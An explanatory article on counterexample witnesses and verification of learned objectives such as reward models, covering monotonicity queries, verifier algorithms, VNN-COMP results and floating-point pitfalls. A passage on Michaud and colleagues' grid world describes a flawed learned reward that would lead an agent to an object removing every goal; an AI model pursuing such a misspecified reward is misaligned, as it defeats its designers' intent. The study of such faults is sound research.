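# Counterexample witnesses and violation rates in checks of learned objectives

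## What is a counterexample witness, and what does it prove?

A learned objective is a trained function whose output people use as a score to maximise or to base decisions on. Banks use such functions to rate loan applicants. Language model developers fit a network, called a reward model, to people's preferences between answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Control engineers train safety certificates, functions whose value at a given state indicates whether a machine can stay out of danger from there.

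Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) explain in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that people train reward functions because they cannot write the right ones by hand. Nobody then knows exactly what the trained function rewards. In one of their examples, a car's learned function rewards braking when the dashboard brake light is on, because the two occurred together in the training data. Michaud and colleagues argued for examining the learned function before training a system on it, because it is often unclear whether a finished system misbehaves due to a wrong function or a problem in the later training.

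One way to examine a score is to choose a general rule it should obey and look for an input that breaks the rule. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues mention two such rules: an applicant with a higher salary should get a higher loan, all else equal, and a drone should slow down as it nears the ground. A counterexample witness (a witness, for short) is a specific input, or pair of inputs, on which the rule fails. Anyone who has the scoring function can run it on the witness and see the failure again.

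### Properties, domains and witnesses

A property is a statement that should hold for every input in a stated set, called its domain. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) writes a property as two sets, a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. A function f has the property when f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A counterexample is any x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y.

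A toy reward, small enough to check by hand, makes the remaining definitions concrete. It scores an answer by its quality q and its length l, each a number from 0 to 3:

r(q, l) = q − 2·max(0, q + l − 5.9)

The domain is the square of all such pairs (q, l). The penalty is zero unless quality and length add up to more than 5.9, so the reward equals the quality over most of the square. The property "the reward never exceeds 3" is true on this domain because quality is at most 3 and the penalty can only lower the reward.

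Many of the rules people want a score to follow concern how it responds to changes in the input. Invariance means that a particular change leaves the score the same. For example, two answers of equal quality should score the same, whatever their lengths. Monotonicity means that raising a particular feature of the input, all else equal, never lowers the score. For example, if two answers have the same length, the better one should not score lower.

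Sivaraman and colleagues define a witness against monotonicity exactly. Two inputs x and x′ from the domain form a counterexample pair for feature i of a function f when

- x[i] ≤ x′[i],
- x[k] = x′[k] for every other feature k, and
- f(x) > f(x′).

The two inputs agree everywhere except in one feature, and the input with the larger value gets the lower score. The first condition allows equal values, but then x and x′ are the same input and the third condition cannot hold. The second condition keeps all else equal. Without it, a better answer could score lower merely because it was also longer, and the pair would not refute any claim about quality. Sivaraman and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that predicts house prices and whose estimate drops when the number of rooms goes from three to four. They also note that a function is monotone in several features jointly exactly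 when no single feature has a counterexample pair, so a checker can test the features one at a time. For an invariance witness, the inputs must also agree in every other feature, but the scores need only differ, in either direction.

Invariance and monotonicity are relational properties, meaning that they compare the function's outputs on two or more inputs. "The reward never exceeds 3" is not relational, since a single input with a score of 3.1 would refute it. Boetius and Leue explain why a relational property needs a different form of witness. If a check fixes a reference image in advance and tests whether all nearby images get the same label, the right label is already known, so one mislabelled neighbour refutes the claim. A rule about the whole domain has no such fixed reference, so refuting it takes a pair of outputs.

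Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study one such rule, global robustness, in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. It requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get outputs within δ of each other, so the witness is again a pair. Other rules need larger groups of inputs. For example, Boetius and Leue formalise a fairness rule under which people who differ only in a sensitive attribute must all get the same classification. If the attribute has five possible values, the check compares five inputs at once.

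### The toy reward's two witnesses

Three inputs near the top corner of the square are enough to break both rules.

| Quality q | Length l | q + l − 5.9 | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 3 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0 | 3 |

The pair (2.9, 3) and (3, 3) is a monotonicity witness in q. Both points lie in the domain and have length 3, but the second has higher quality and a lower score, 2.8 against 2.9. The pair (3, 2.9) and (3, 3) is an invariance witness in l, because the quality is 3 in both and the score falls from 3 to 2.8 when the length changes.

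The check for these pairs is the same whether they came from a lucky guess or an elaborate solver. The checker confirms that the inputs lie in the domain and differ only where they are allowed to, runs the function on each, and compares the scores.

The problem occurs when q + l exceeds 5.9. The reward then becomes 11.8 − q − 2l, so each extra unit of quality lowers it by one and each extra unit of length lowers it by two.

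### One failure against any number of passes

A claim about all inputs is false if even one input violates it. Passing cases can't prove the claim true, because an untested input may still violate it.

Suppose a tester tries the toy reward at every combination of q and l in steps of 0.5. That makes 49 inputs. For each of the seven lengths there are 21 pairs that differ only in quality, so the tester can make 147 comparisons, and every one of them passes. At length 3, for instance, quality 2.5 scores 2.5 and quality 3 scores 2.8, which looks fine. In between, the score climbs to 2.9 and comes down again, and the grid steps right over the peak. Monotonicity in q is false all the same. (The same grid does catch the failure of invariance, since (3, 2.5) scores 3 and (3, 3) scores 2.8.)

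The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. In *On the reliability of programs*, he estimated that trying every multiplication once would take 30,000 years. Any feasible set of tests covers a negligible share of such a domain. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses an exception. If a function has finitely many inputs, passing a test on every one proves that it has no bugs. For example, a credit score computed from ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible inputs, and a laptop can test them all.

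The toy reward has infinitely many inputs, so a proof about it has to come from the formula, which is sometimes easy. If the length is restricted to at most 2.9, q + l cannot exceed 5.9, so the penalty is always zero and r = q, which rises with quality and does not depend on length. Both rules are false on the full square but true on this slightly smaller domain, so a reader who does not know the claim's domain learns little from a witness.

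Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, makes the asymmetry precise for networks built from ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. (The penalty in the toy reward is one such unit.) Deciding whether a monotonicity rule holds for such a network is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and "complete" means that the question is as hard as any in the class. For networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1, Wurm's certificate is an input that leads to failure. With real-valued inputs, the certificate records which ReLU units are active at the failing input and which side of each of the rule's boundaries the input and output fall on. Solving a system of linear constraints then confirms that such an input exists. The definition of co-NP does not guarantee an equally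 short certificate for a rule that holds.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a property holds for all inputs in the domain or to return a witness. For example, a verifier checking whether the toy reward is monotonic in q should return a pair such as (2.9, 3) and (3, 3). Many papers on language models also use "verifier" for a program that marks answers right or wrong during training, but "answer checker" is a clearer name for such a program. A falsifier is a search method that looks for witnesses but cannot prove that none exists. One of the simplest falsifiers draws random pairs of inputs and compares their scores.

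A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. One that declared the toy reward monotone based on the 147 grid comparisons would be unsound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a witness. The developers of the verifier PyRAT claim this for ReLU networks in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Definitions of completeness vary, so it helps to check which one a tool's makers intend when comparing tools. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) counts an algorithm as complete if it recognises every true property as true, and doesn't mention witnesses, while Boetius and Leue require only that the verifier terminate.

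In practice, the user writes a query that describes a counterexample to the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard language for such queries. The solver either returns concrete inputs that satisfy the description or reports that none exist, which amounts to a proof of the property. In a monotonicity query, the user names the same network twice, once for each member of the pair. For the toy reward, the user would ask for values q ≤ q′ and a shared length l, all between 0 and 3, such that r(q, l) > r(q′, l).

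A run can also end with no answer, because time ran out, the program crashed, or its method was too coarse to decide. The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses the same possible outcomes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or witness earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, error or "unknown" earns nothing. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of the main track's 3,373 instances and found a witness in 1,182, which leaves 209 without a correct answer.

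SobolBox, which is essentially a falsifier, entered eleven benchmarks in the same competition and found 355 witnesses. When its search finds no violation, it sometimes reports that the property holds. Its developer describes those reports as high-confidence but unsound, because they depend on the outputs the search reached.

Incomplete tools can also raise false alarms. Many of them analyze an approximation of the network, and Fukuda and colleagues note that such a tool may return a pair that does not break the rule. The pair is only a candidate until someone runs the real network on it to check whether it breaks the rule.

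### What the witness leaves open

The witness pair (2.9, 3) and (3, 3) proves that the toy reward is not monotone in quality on its domain, however many other tests pass. It gives very little information about how often the rule fails. The function 5.8 − q gives the same two scores on this pair, but it ranks the worse answer higher in every comparison, while the toy reward does so only in one corner of its domain. The witness alone therefore can't distinguish the two functions. They differ in their violation rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution breaks the property, which must be estimated statistically.

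A witness also doesn't establish how large the failure can be. A verifier could just as well have returned (2.95, 3) and (3, 3), which score 2.85 and 2.8, a drop half as large as the first pair's. The first pair's drop of 0.1 is the largest that raising quality can cause under this reward, but showing this requires the formula.

The cause of a failure is also visible in a one-line formula, but a trained network has no such formula to read, so explaining its failure may take several well-chosen inputs. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a small grid world in which an agent should receive 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. A map of the pixels to which the function was most sensitive led them to suspect that it gave a high reward whenever no goal block was visible. They tested this with inputs made by hand. When they removed the goal, the function returned a value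 close to 1 instead of the correct 0. When they put two goals on the grid and the agent on one of them, it returned a value close to 0 instead of the correct 1.

Each of those inputs proves the learned reward wrong but doesn't show how much the error matters. Agents trained on the faulty function earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the correct one, even in a new version of the world with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues also imagined a world in which the fault would be ruinous. If the world contained an object that removed every goal block when the agent reached it, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn nothing.

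## How does a verifier find a witness?

A verifier first negates the rule, so "the rule holds for every input" becomes "some input breaks the rule". It writes the negated statement as constraints on unknown numbers, and a solver searches for numbers that satisfy all of them. If it finds them, those numbers are a witness.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) followed this procedure for a program that rates how feasible attacks on an AI system are. Its inputs are grades from 0 to 3 for 62 security controls. A compiler generates the program's rules from MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and from mappings and scoring rubrics that people specify. Nothing in the program is trained, so it is not a learned objective, but it should obey a familiar kind of rule, that strengthening the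 controls must never raise the rated feasibility of an attack. The negation of this rule describes two lists of grades, where the second is at least as strong on every control but gets a higher feasibility rating. There are 4⁶² possible lists, about 2 × 10³⁷, which is too many to try, so Huang and colleagues used a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which handles logical formulas that contain arithmetic. They split this rule and three others into 302 queries, and the solver proved that none of them had a solution.

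A trained network needs one more step, because the solver must also have the network itself in the form of constraints.

### Writing the network as constraints

Most of a network is already in the right form. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, which is a linear equation. The activation function that follows is the difficult part. A ReLU outputs y = max(0, a) for an input a, and its graph has a bend at zero. Each side of the bend is a straight line, though, so two linear cases describe the unit exactly:

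- off: a ≤ 0 and y = 0
- on: a ≥ 0 and y = a

At a = 0 both cases apply and give the same output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that a network built from such pieces can be translated into a logical formula whose length grows only in proportion to the network's size.

The formula is short, but it contains an either-or for every ReLU. An SMT solver can work with either-ors directly. A mixed-integer solver, which optimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers, needs them in numerical form. Liu, Han and colleagues, in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a common encoding with one extra variable z, which must be 0 or 1. If L and U are the lowest and highest values that a can take on the domain, the constraints are

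y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ U·z, y ≤ a − L·(1 − z)

When z = 0, the third constraint forces y to 0, and the second allows only inputs with a ≤ 0. When z = 1, the second and fourth constraints together force y to equal a. In the toy reward, the input to the penalty's ReLU is a = q + l − 5.9, which ranges from L = −5.9 to U = 0.1 on the full square.

### Two copies with tied inputs

A monotonicity rule compares two scores, so the constraints must include two copies of the network with identical weights. For the toy reward, the copies score (q, l) as r and (q′, l) as r′, and the user adds the constraints q ≤ q′ and r > r′. For invariance to length, the copies would share q but have separate lengths l and l′, with no constraint on which is larger. The constraint r > r′ is still enough, because swapping the two inputs turns any pair with r < r′ into a solution.

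Boetius and Leue show how to do this for relational properties in general, using an ordinary verifier that accepts only one network. They build a larger network around copies of the network being checked. At the front, a small hand-constructed network generates the inputs to compare. For monotonicity, it takes two values of the chosen feature and sends the smaller to one copy and the larger to the other. ReLU units can do this because max(a, b) equals ReLU(a − b) + b. At the back, another small network computes a number that is negative exactly when the copies' outputs break the rule, so the rule holds if and only if the combined network never outputs a negative number. Their monotonicity example orders the chosen feature but lets the other features of the two inputs differ, so a pair may break the rule because of those other features. Giving both copies the same values for the other features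 corrects this.

Until recently, people had to build such combined networks themselves. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, assumed a single network with one input and one output, and Roy and colleagues name two drawbacks of merging the copies into one file to get around this. The solver cannot share what it has worked out about one copy with the other, and the file it checks is not the file that people deploy. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version in December 2025 that removes the restriction. A user can now declare a network, declare a second one as equal to the first, and state the constraints between them. For the toy reward, the body of the query looks like this:

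```
(declare-network reward
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output Ra real [1]))
(declare-network reward_copy
  (equal-to reward)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output Rb real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= B[0] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 3.0)))
(assert (<= A[0] B[0]))
(assert (== A[1] B[1]))
(assert (> Ra[0] Rb[0]))
```

Position 0 of each input holds the quality and position 1 holds the length. The third assertion puts the qualities in order, and the fourth makes the lengths equal. Together with the first two, they keep both inputs inside the square. The last assertion requires the score to drop. The "equal-to" line requires both declarations to use the same model file, so the solver can carry bounds from one copy to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make it drastically more efficient. A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks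 with the same structure but different weights, such as a scoring network before and after retraining.

Tool developers adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in that format. A new benchmark of 50 monotonicity queries on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

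Some relational questions need only one copy of the network. Liu and colleagues fix one member of the pair to a real data point and search for the other. They tried this on a network trained on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. The network's score should be monotone in 4 of the 13 features. For one person in the data, plots of the score against each of these four features looked monotone. But another input that was no higher on any of the four, and identical on the other nine, got a higher score. The plots did not show this violation because each varied only one feature, and this input differed in several.

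Liu and colleagues also check the whole domain with one copy, by searching for a point where the score's slope in the chosen feature is negative. In the toy reward, the slope in q is 1 − 2z, where z is 1 if the penalty is on. It falls to −1 near the top corner, so the reward is not monotone. The method can report a false violation at the bends, where a ReLU network has no single slope. For example, if the length is at most 2.9, the toy reward is monotone in quality, but the constraints still allow z = 1 at the single point (3, 2.9), so the check would report a slope of −1 there. Comparing the actual scores of a pair of inputs avoids this ambiguity.

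### Solving the toy reward by hand

The two copies of the toy reward contain one ReLU each, so there are four combinations of on and off. Within each combination, every constraint is linear. The verifier maximises the drop D = r(q, l) − r(q′, l), with q ≤ q′, and a positive D is a violation.

| Penalty at (q, l) | Penalty at (q′, l) | Drop D | Largest D on the full square |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | q − q′ | 0 |
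| off | on | q + q′ + 2l − 11.8 | 0.1 |
| on | off | 0, since q = q′ | 0 |
| on | on | q′ − q | 0.1 |

With both penalties off, the reward is just the quality, and the better answer cannot score lower.

When the penalty is off for the first answer and on for the second, the second answer's score is 11.8 − q′ − 2l, which gives the drop in the table. The penalty is off for the first answer only if q ≤ 5.9 − l. Substituting the largest permitted q gives D ≤ q′ + l − 5.9. Both q′ and l are at most 3, so D is at most 0.1, and it reaches 0.1 only at q = 2.9, q′ = 3 and l = 3.

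In the opposite combination, the penalty is on at the lower quality and off at the higher one. This is possible only when both answers are exactly at the bend, in which case they are the same answer and the drop is zero.

With both penalties on, each extra unit of quality lowers the reward by one, so D = q′ − q, and every pair with q < q′ is a witness. The first penalty is on only if q ≥ 5.9 − l, so q is at least 2.9. Since q′ is at most 3, the largest drop is again 0.1. It occurs at the same pair as before because a ReLU exactly at its bend belongs to both cases.

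Two of the four cases therefore allow a violation, and the largest violation occurs when q goes from 2.9 to 3 at l = 3. The user has to ask for the maximum to be sure of getting this pair rather than another one.

The rule holds on the smaller domain, where lengths go up to 2.9. The bounds in the second and fourth cases (q′ + l − 5.9 and l − 2.9) are at most 0 there, so a complete verifier would report the rule as proved.

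### Avoiding most of the cases

Checking the cases one by one quickly becomes impractical, because each ReLU doubles their number. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so a monotonicity query, which uses two copies of a network, has 600 ReLUs and 2⁶⁰⁰ cases, more than 10¹⁸⁰. Verifiers therefore rely on ruling out large groups of cases at once.

One way comes from SMT solvers. NeuralSAT, which Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 entrants, provisionally sets some ReLUs to on or off and checks whether the remaining constraints can still hold. If they cannot, it identifies which choices clashed and adds a rule against that combination. In the toy problem, the clash between "on at q" and "off at q′" would give the rule "if the penalty is on at q, it is on at q′". A rule involving only a few of 600 ReLUs removes a large share of the combinations.

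A mixed-integer solver first lets each z take any value from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1. This leaves a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The relaxed problem permits everything the real network does and some things it doesn't, so its largest drop is at least as large as the true one. If that drop is not positive, the rule holds. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver can therefore prove monotonicity before finishing the exact search, as soon as its upper bound on the drop is not positive. In 2020 they considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables.

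Bound propagation takes even less computation. It starts from the ranges of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper bound for each unit. These bounds show that many ReLUs are either on or off for the whole domain, so the verifier doesn't need to consider both cases for them. Modern tools also propagate linear expressions forward or backward, which preserves some of the relationships between units. They run the calculation on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 combine bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts whenever the bounds are too loose.

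### False alarms and splitting

The toy reward shows how a loose bound causes a false alarm. A weaker rule, that raising quality never lowers the score by more than 0.15, is true on the full square. But when z can take any value between 0 and 1, the penalty's ReLU can take any value between its true value, max(0, q + l − 5.9), and (q + l)/60, so its graph is a filled triangle instead of a bent line.

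The largest drop in this relaxed problem is about 0.197, which occurs, for example, at q = q′ = 2.9 with l = 3. The two answers are identical, but the relaxation sets the ReLU output to 0 in the first copy and about 0.098 in the second, and the reward subtracts twice that amount. Because the bound is above 0.15, the verifier cannot prove the rule. The pair is not a real counterexample either, since the actual function gives 2.9 for both answers.

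Splitting resolves this. The verifier divides the problem according to whether the penalty is off or on at (q′, l):

- If it is off, the second score is just q′, and the drop cannot be positive.
- If it is on, the ReLU's output is exactly q′ + l − 5.9, and the largest drop is 0.1, even though the first copy's ReLU is still relaxed.

Both bounds are below 0.15, so the verifier proves the weaker rule after a single split. For the original rule, which allows no drop, it finds the real witness in the second part, with q = 2.9, q′ = 3 and l = 3. In both runs the verifier checked two parts instead of four cases.

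Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes a bound for each part, discards the parts where no violation is possible, and splits the rest. Each split makes one more ReLU exact, so once every ReLU in a part has been split, a linear program gives a definite answer for that part. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. A verifier can also split the input ranges, which tightens the bounds in each piece. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

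Bounds on a relational property can also be loose when a tool treats the two copies separately. With lengths up to 2.9, each toy score lies between 0 and 3, so the tool can only conclude that the drop is at most 3. The candidate that gives this bound has q = 3 and q′ = 0, which contradicts q ≤ q′. *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, addresses this with difference tracking. Its verifier, RaVeN, bounds the difference between the two copies at every layer, as well as each copy's values. In the toy example, the penalty is zero in both copies and the drop is −(q′ − q). Since the inputs satisfy q′ − q ≥ 0, the drop is at most 0, which proves the rule without any splitting. RaVeN is sound but incomplete, so on a harder network it can still end without a proof or a witness.

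### Trying the cheap search first

A witness is valid however a tool finds it, so many tools try a quick search first, usually projected gradient descent. For a monotonicity rule, the search starts from a pair of inputs, computes the direction in which the drop grows fastest, takes a step that way, and moves the pair back into the permitted domain if the step took it outside. Computing a network's gradient takes little more computation than running the network, so a tool can take many steps from many starting pairs.

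A simple search finds most of the witnesses that the best tools find. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, runs projected gradient descent and then two successively tighter forms of bound propagation, without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 witnesses in the main track, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The more elaborate methods therefore helped mainly with proving rules true.

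Gradient search can miss important witnesses, and it easily misses those of the toy reward. If the penalty is off in both copies, the drop is q − q′. Following its gradient closes the gap between the two qualities until the drop is zero, but does not move the length towards 3. The search reaches the faulty corner only if the penalty is already on in the second copy at the start. With q′ and l drawn uniformly from the square, this happens once in 1,800 starts. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient search.

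### Exhaustive search on finite domains

When the domain is small and finite, a checker can try every input. If quality and length come in steps of 0.1, the toy reward has 961 inputs. At each length, the checker only needs to compare neighbouring quality levels, because if the score drops between a lower quality level and a higher one, it must drop at one of the single steps between them. This takes 930 comparisons, and only the step from quality 2.9 to 3 at length 3 fails. The two inputs in this pair are as close as the grid allows, which makes the fault easier to locate than a pair with a large gap would.

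Exhaustive search can also find a shortest witness in systems that move from state to state. It visits states in order of their distance from the start, so the first failure it finds is one of the nearest. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, used it on a model of an AI agent's control software. The model had 291 reachable states, and the search found faults planted in altered versions after 4, 5 and 8 steps. Other solvers generally return the first witness they find, which may not be the shortest.

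### Why the worst case is hard

Wurm's 2025 paper on extracted rules showed that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. In September 2026, Wurm gave a new proof that builds the hard networks explicitly and uses only ReLU units. The proof shows that a fast monotonicity checker could also quickly decide whether a logical formula has a solution, which no known method can do for every formula.

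The formulas consist of clauses over yes-or-no variables. Each clause has up to three options, such as "a or not b or c", and a solution has to satisfy every clause. Wurm first builds a ReLU network M with one input per variable. When every input is 0 or 1, M outputs the number of satisfied clauses. The inputs can also be fractions, but the proof shows that rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers M's output, so fractional inputs can't produce a higher output than every 0-or-1 input.

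For a formula with m clauses, the next step is

g(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (m − 1))

This is 1 at a solution, where all m clauses hold. If the formula has no solution, M never exceeds m − 1, and g is 0 everywhere. Finally, Wurm adds one more input t, between 0 and 1, and forms

f(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

The network f is monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution. If there is no solution, f is always 0 and therefore monotone. If there is a solution z, then f(z, 0) = 1 and f(z, 1) = 0, so raising t lowers the output.

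For example, the clauses "a or b" and "not a or b" both hold when a is false and b is true. At z = (0, 1), M is 2 and g is 1, so the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are a witness pair with outputs 1 and 0. If the clause "not b" is added, at most two of the three clauses can hold, so the formula has no solution, g is 0 everywhere, and f is constant. A violation needs g(z) > 0, and rounding any such z to zeros and ones gives a solution of the formula, so finding a witness amounts to solving the formula.

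This is a worst-case result. Unless P = NP, no method is fast on every ReLU network, but a method could still be fast on the networks people train. Boetius and Leue suggest that trained networks use far less than their full combinatorial potential, and that this may explain why branch and bound works on some of them.

Checking a witness is much easier than finding it. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so checking a pair takes roughly 26,000 multiplications to run the network on both members, plus one comparison. Once the on-or-off state of every ReLU in both copies is known, only linear constraints remain, and these have solutions with a reasonable number of digits, which keeps witnesses manageable in size.

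Sigmoid networks lack this last advantage. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve with no straight pieces, so the query can't be split into cases with linear constraints. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity for the usual sigmoid networks is ∀ℝ-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Most researchers believe that problem is harder than anything in co-NP. In Wurm's view, this explains why existing monotonicity checkers either accept only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness. A checker can still enclose the curve between straight lines and use branch and bound, but it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer. If it finds a pair with a clear drop in the score, checking the pair still takes two runs of the network.

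### How large a network can be

The 2026 competition gives a good idea of what complete verifiers can handle. The table shows four of the 24 main-track benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | What the query covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of flight states |
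| TinyImageNet | image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes to one image |
| VGGNet-16 | image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one and all pixels of one image |

α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Each benchmark is worth at most 100, so it must have earned points on all of them, including VGGNet-16. The score does not separate proofs from witnesses, however, and a witness against a huge network can come from a cheap search.

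The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest networks in the table are checked only on inputs near a single image, where bounds are tight and most ReLUs stay either active or inactive. A rule such as "a better answer never scores lower" has to hold across the whole domain. The closest match in the table is cersyve, whose networks are learned safety certificates with at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

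Even local questions can take too long to answer. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. It timed out on 14.3% of the queries about one wide seven-layer network, but on only 1.3% of those about another network with the same architecture that was trained and tested with larger changes to the image.

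## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A verifier is a program, and programs have bugs. If it reports that a rule is broken, the user can confirm the failure by running the network on the witness. There is no input to run when it reports that the rule holds, so the user must trust the verifier or check its work another way.

### Replaying a witness

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, replays the witnesses that tools submit by running the actual network on them and testing the property on its outputs. A witness file should contain the inputs and the network's outputs. Ladner and colleagues report that some tools omitted the outputs and others gave values different from those of ONNX Runtime, the standard program the organisers use to run the networks. The organisers therefore ignore the reported outputs and compute new ones from the inputs.

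Replay also settles disagreements between tools. The organisers usually don't know in advance whether a property holds, so a tool that reports a violation has to prove it. Its answer counts as correct if and only if its witness passes the replay.

The rule can be harsh on a tool whose answers are right but whose witnesses are damaged. Agate, a new verifier by David Shriver, entered the 2026 competition with a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its witnesses for submission. It finished with 955 incorrect results, no valid witnesses and a score of zero. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where the winning tool found 662 violations, Agate received 661 penalties. Its search had probably found most of the real violations, but with corrupted witnesses, a user could not have told these answers from false ones.

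When a witness passes, the quality of the tool that found it doesn't matter. A team at Stony Brook University used the AI coding agent Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months. Anyone can confirm its 1,161 witnesses without reading its code. Four tools found a witness for every one of the competition's 50 monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, so all 50 rules are false, even if those tools have bugs elsewhere.

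### Witnesses that fail on another machine

Computers round numbers, which can make a replay ambiguous. The main machine learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, which keep about seven significant digits. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000024 apart. If the true scores of two answers in this range differ by 0.00000001, the computed scores may be equal or in the wrong order.

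The result can also depend on the machine. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c is not always equal to a + (b + c), because the computer rounds after each addition. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors and libraries add them in different orders. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that these small rounding differences can compound into different outputs.

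The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into this problem in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues found witnesses that broke the property while the tool was running but not when the organisers replayed them on different hardware. They had not noticed this in earlier competitions. They scored the results once with zero tolerance, counting a witness only if it broke the property in the organisers' replay, and once counting any witness that came within 0.000001 of breaking it. The table gives the results for the main track.

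| Tool | Incorrect results, zero tolerance | Incorrect results, small tolerance | Credited proofs, zero tolerance | Credited proofs, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
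| Total | 62 | 495 | 7,554 | 7,121 |

The small tolerance multiplied the number of incorrect results by eight. All 433 additional errors were proofs that had counted as correct under zero tolerance, and no tool's number of credited witnesses changed. The tolerance allowed borderline witnesses to refute other tools' proofs. Of the 433 errors, 382 came from SobolBox, which is unsurprising because it doesn't produce real proofs. The other 51 came from CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The change made NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

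Neither total shows how many proofs were false. The check with the small tolerance may mark a correct proof wrong if the property holds by less than 0.000001. The check with zero tolerance can miss a false proof, because a tiny violation can disappear when the organisers' machine rounds differently.

### A true formula and a false program

Rounding can also create a violation that the mathematical function doesn't have. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use instead of a sigmoid:

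SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but only about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The denominator for the larger input should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds it up to about 16.0000038. The denominator therefore grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the quotient falls.

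A proof that SoftSign is monotone and a witness that it isn't can therefore both be correct, because the proof is about the formula and the witness is about the program that computes it. In this case the drop is about 0.00000006, which few users would care about. But anyone who claims that "the score is monotone" should still specify whether they mean the formula or the program, since most verifiers analyze the formula and every replay runs the program.

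### Why loosening the inputs changes the question

Before 2026, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting witnesses that missed the specification's constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. Relaxing the constraints can give a solution to a query that had none, and then an accepted witness can contradict a correct proof that the original query has no solution.

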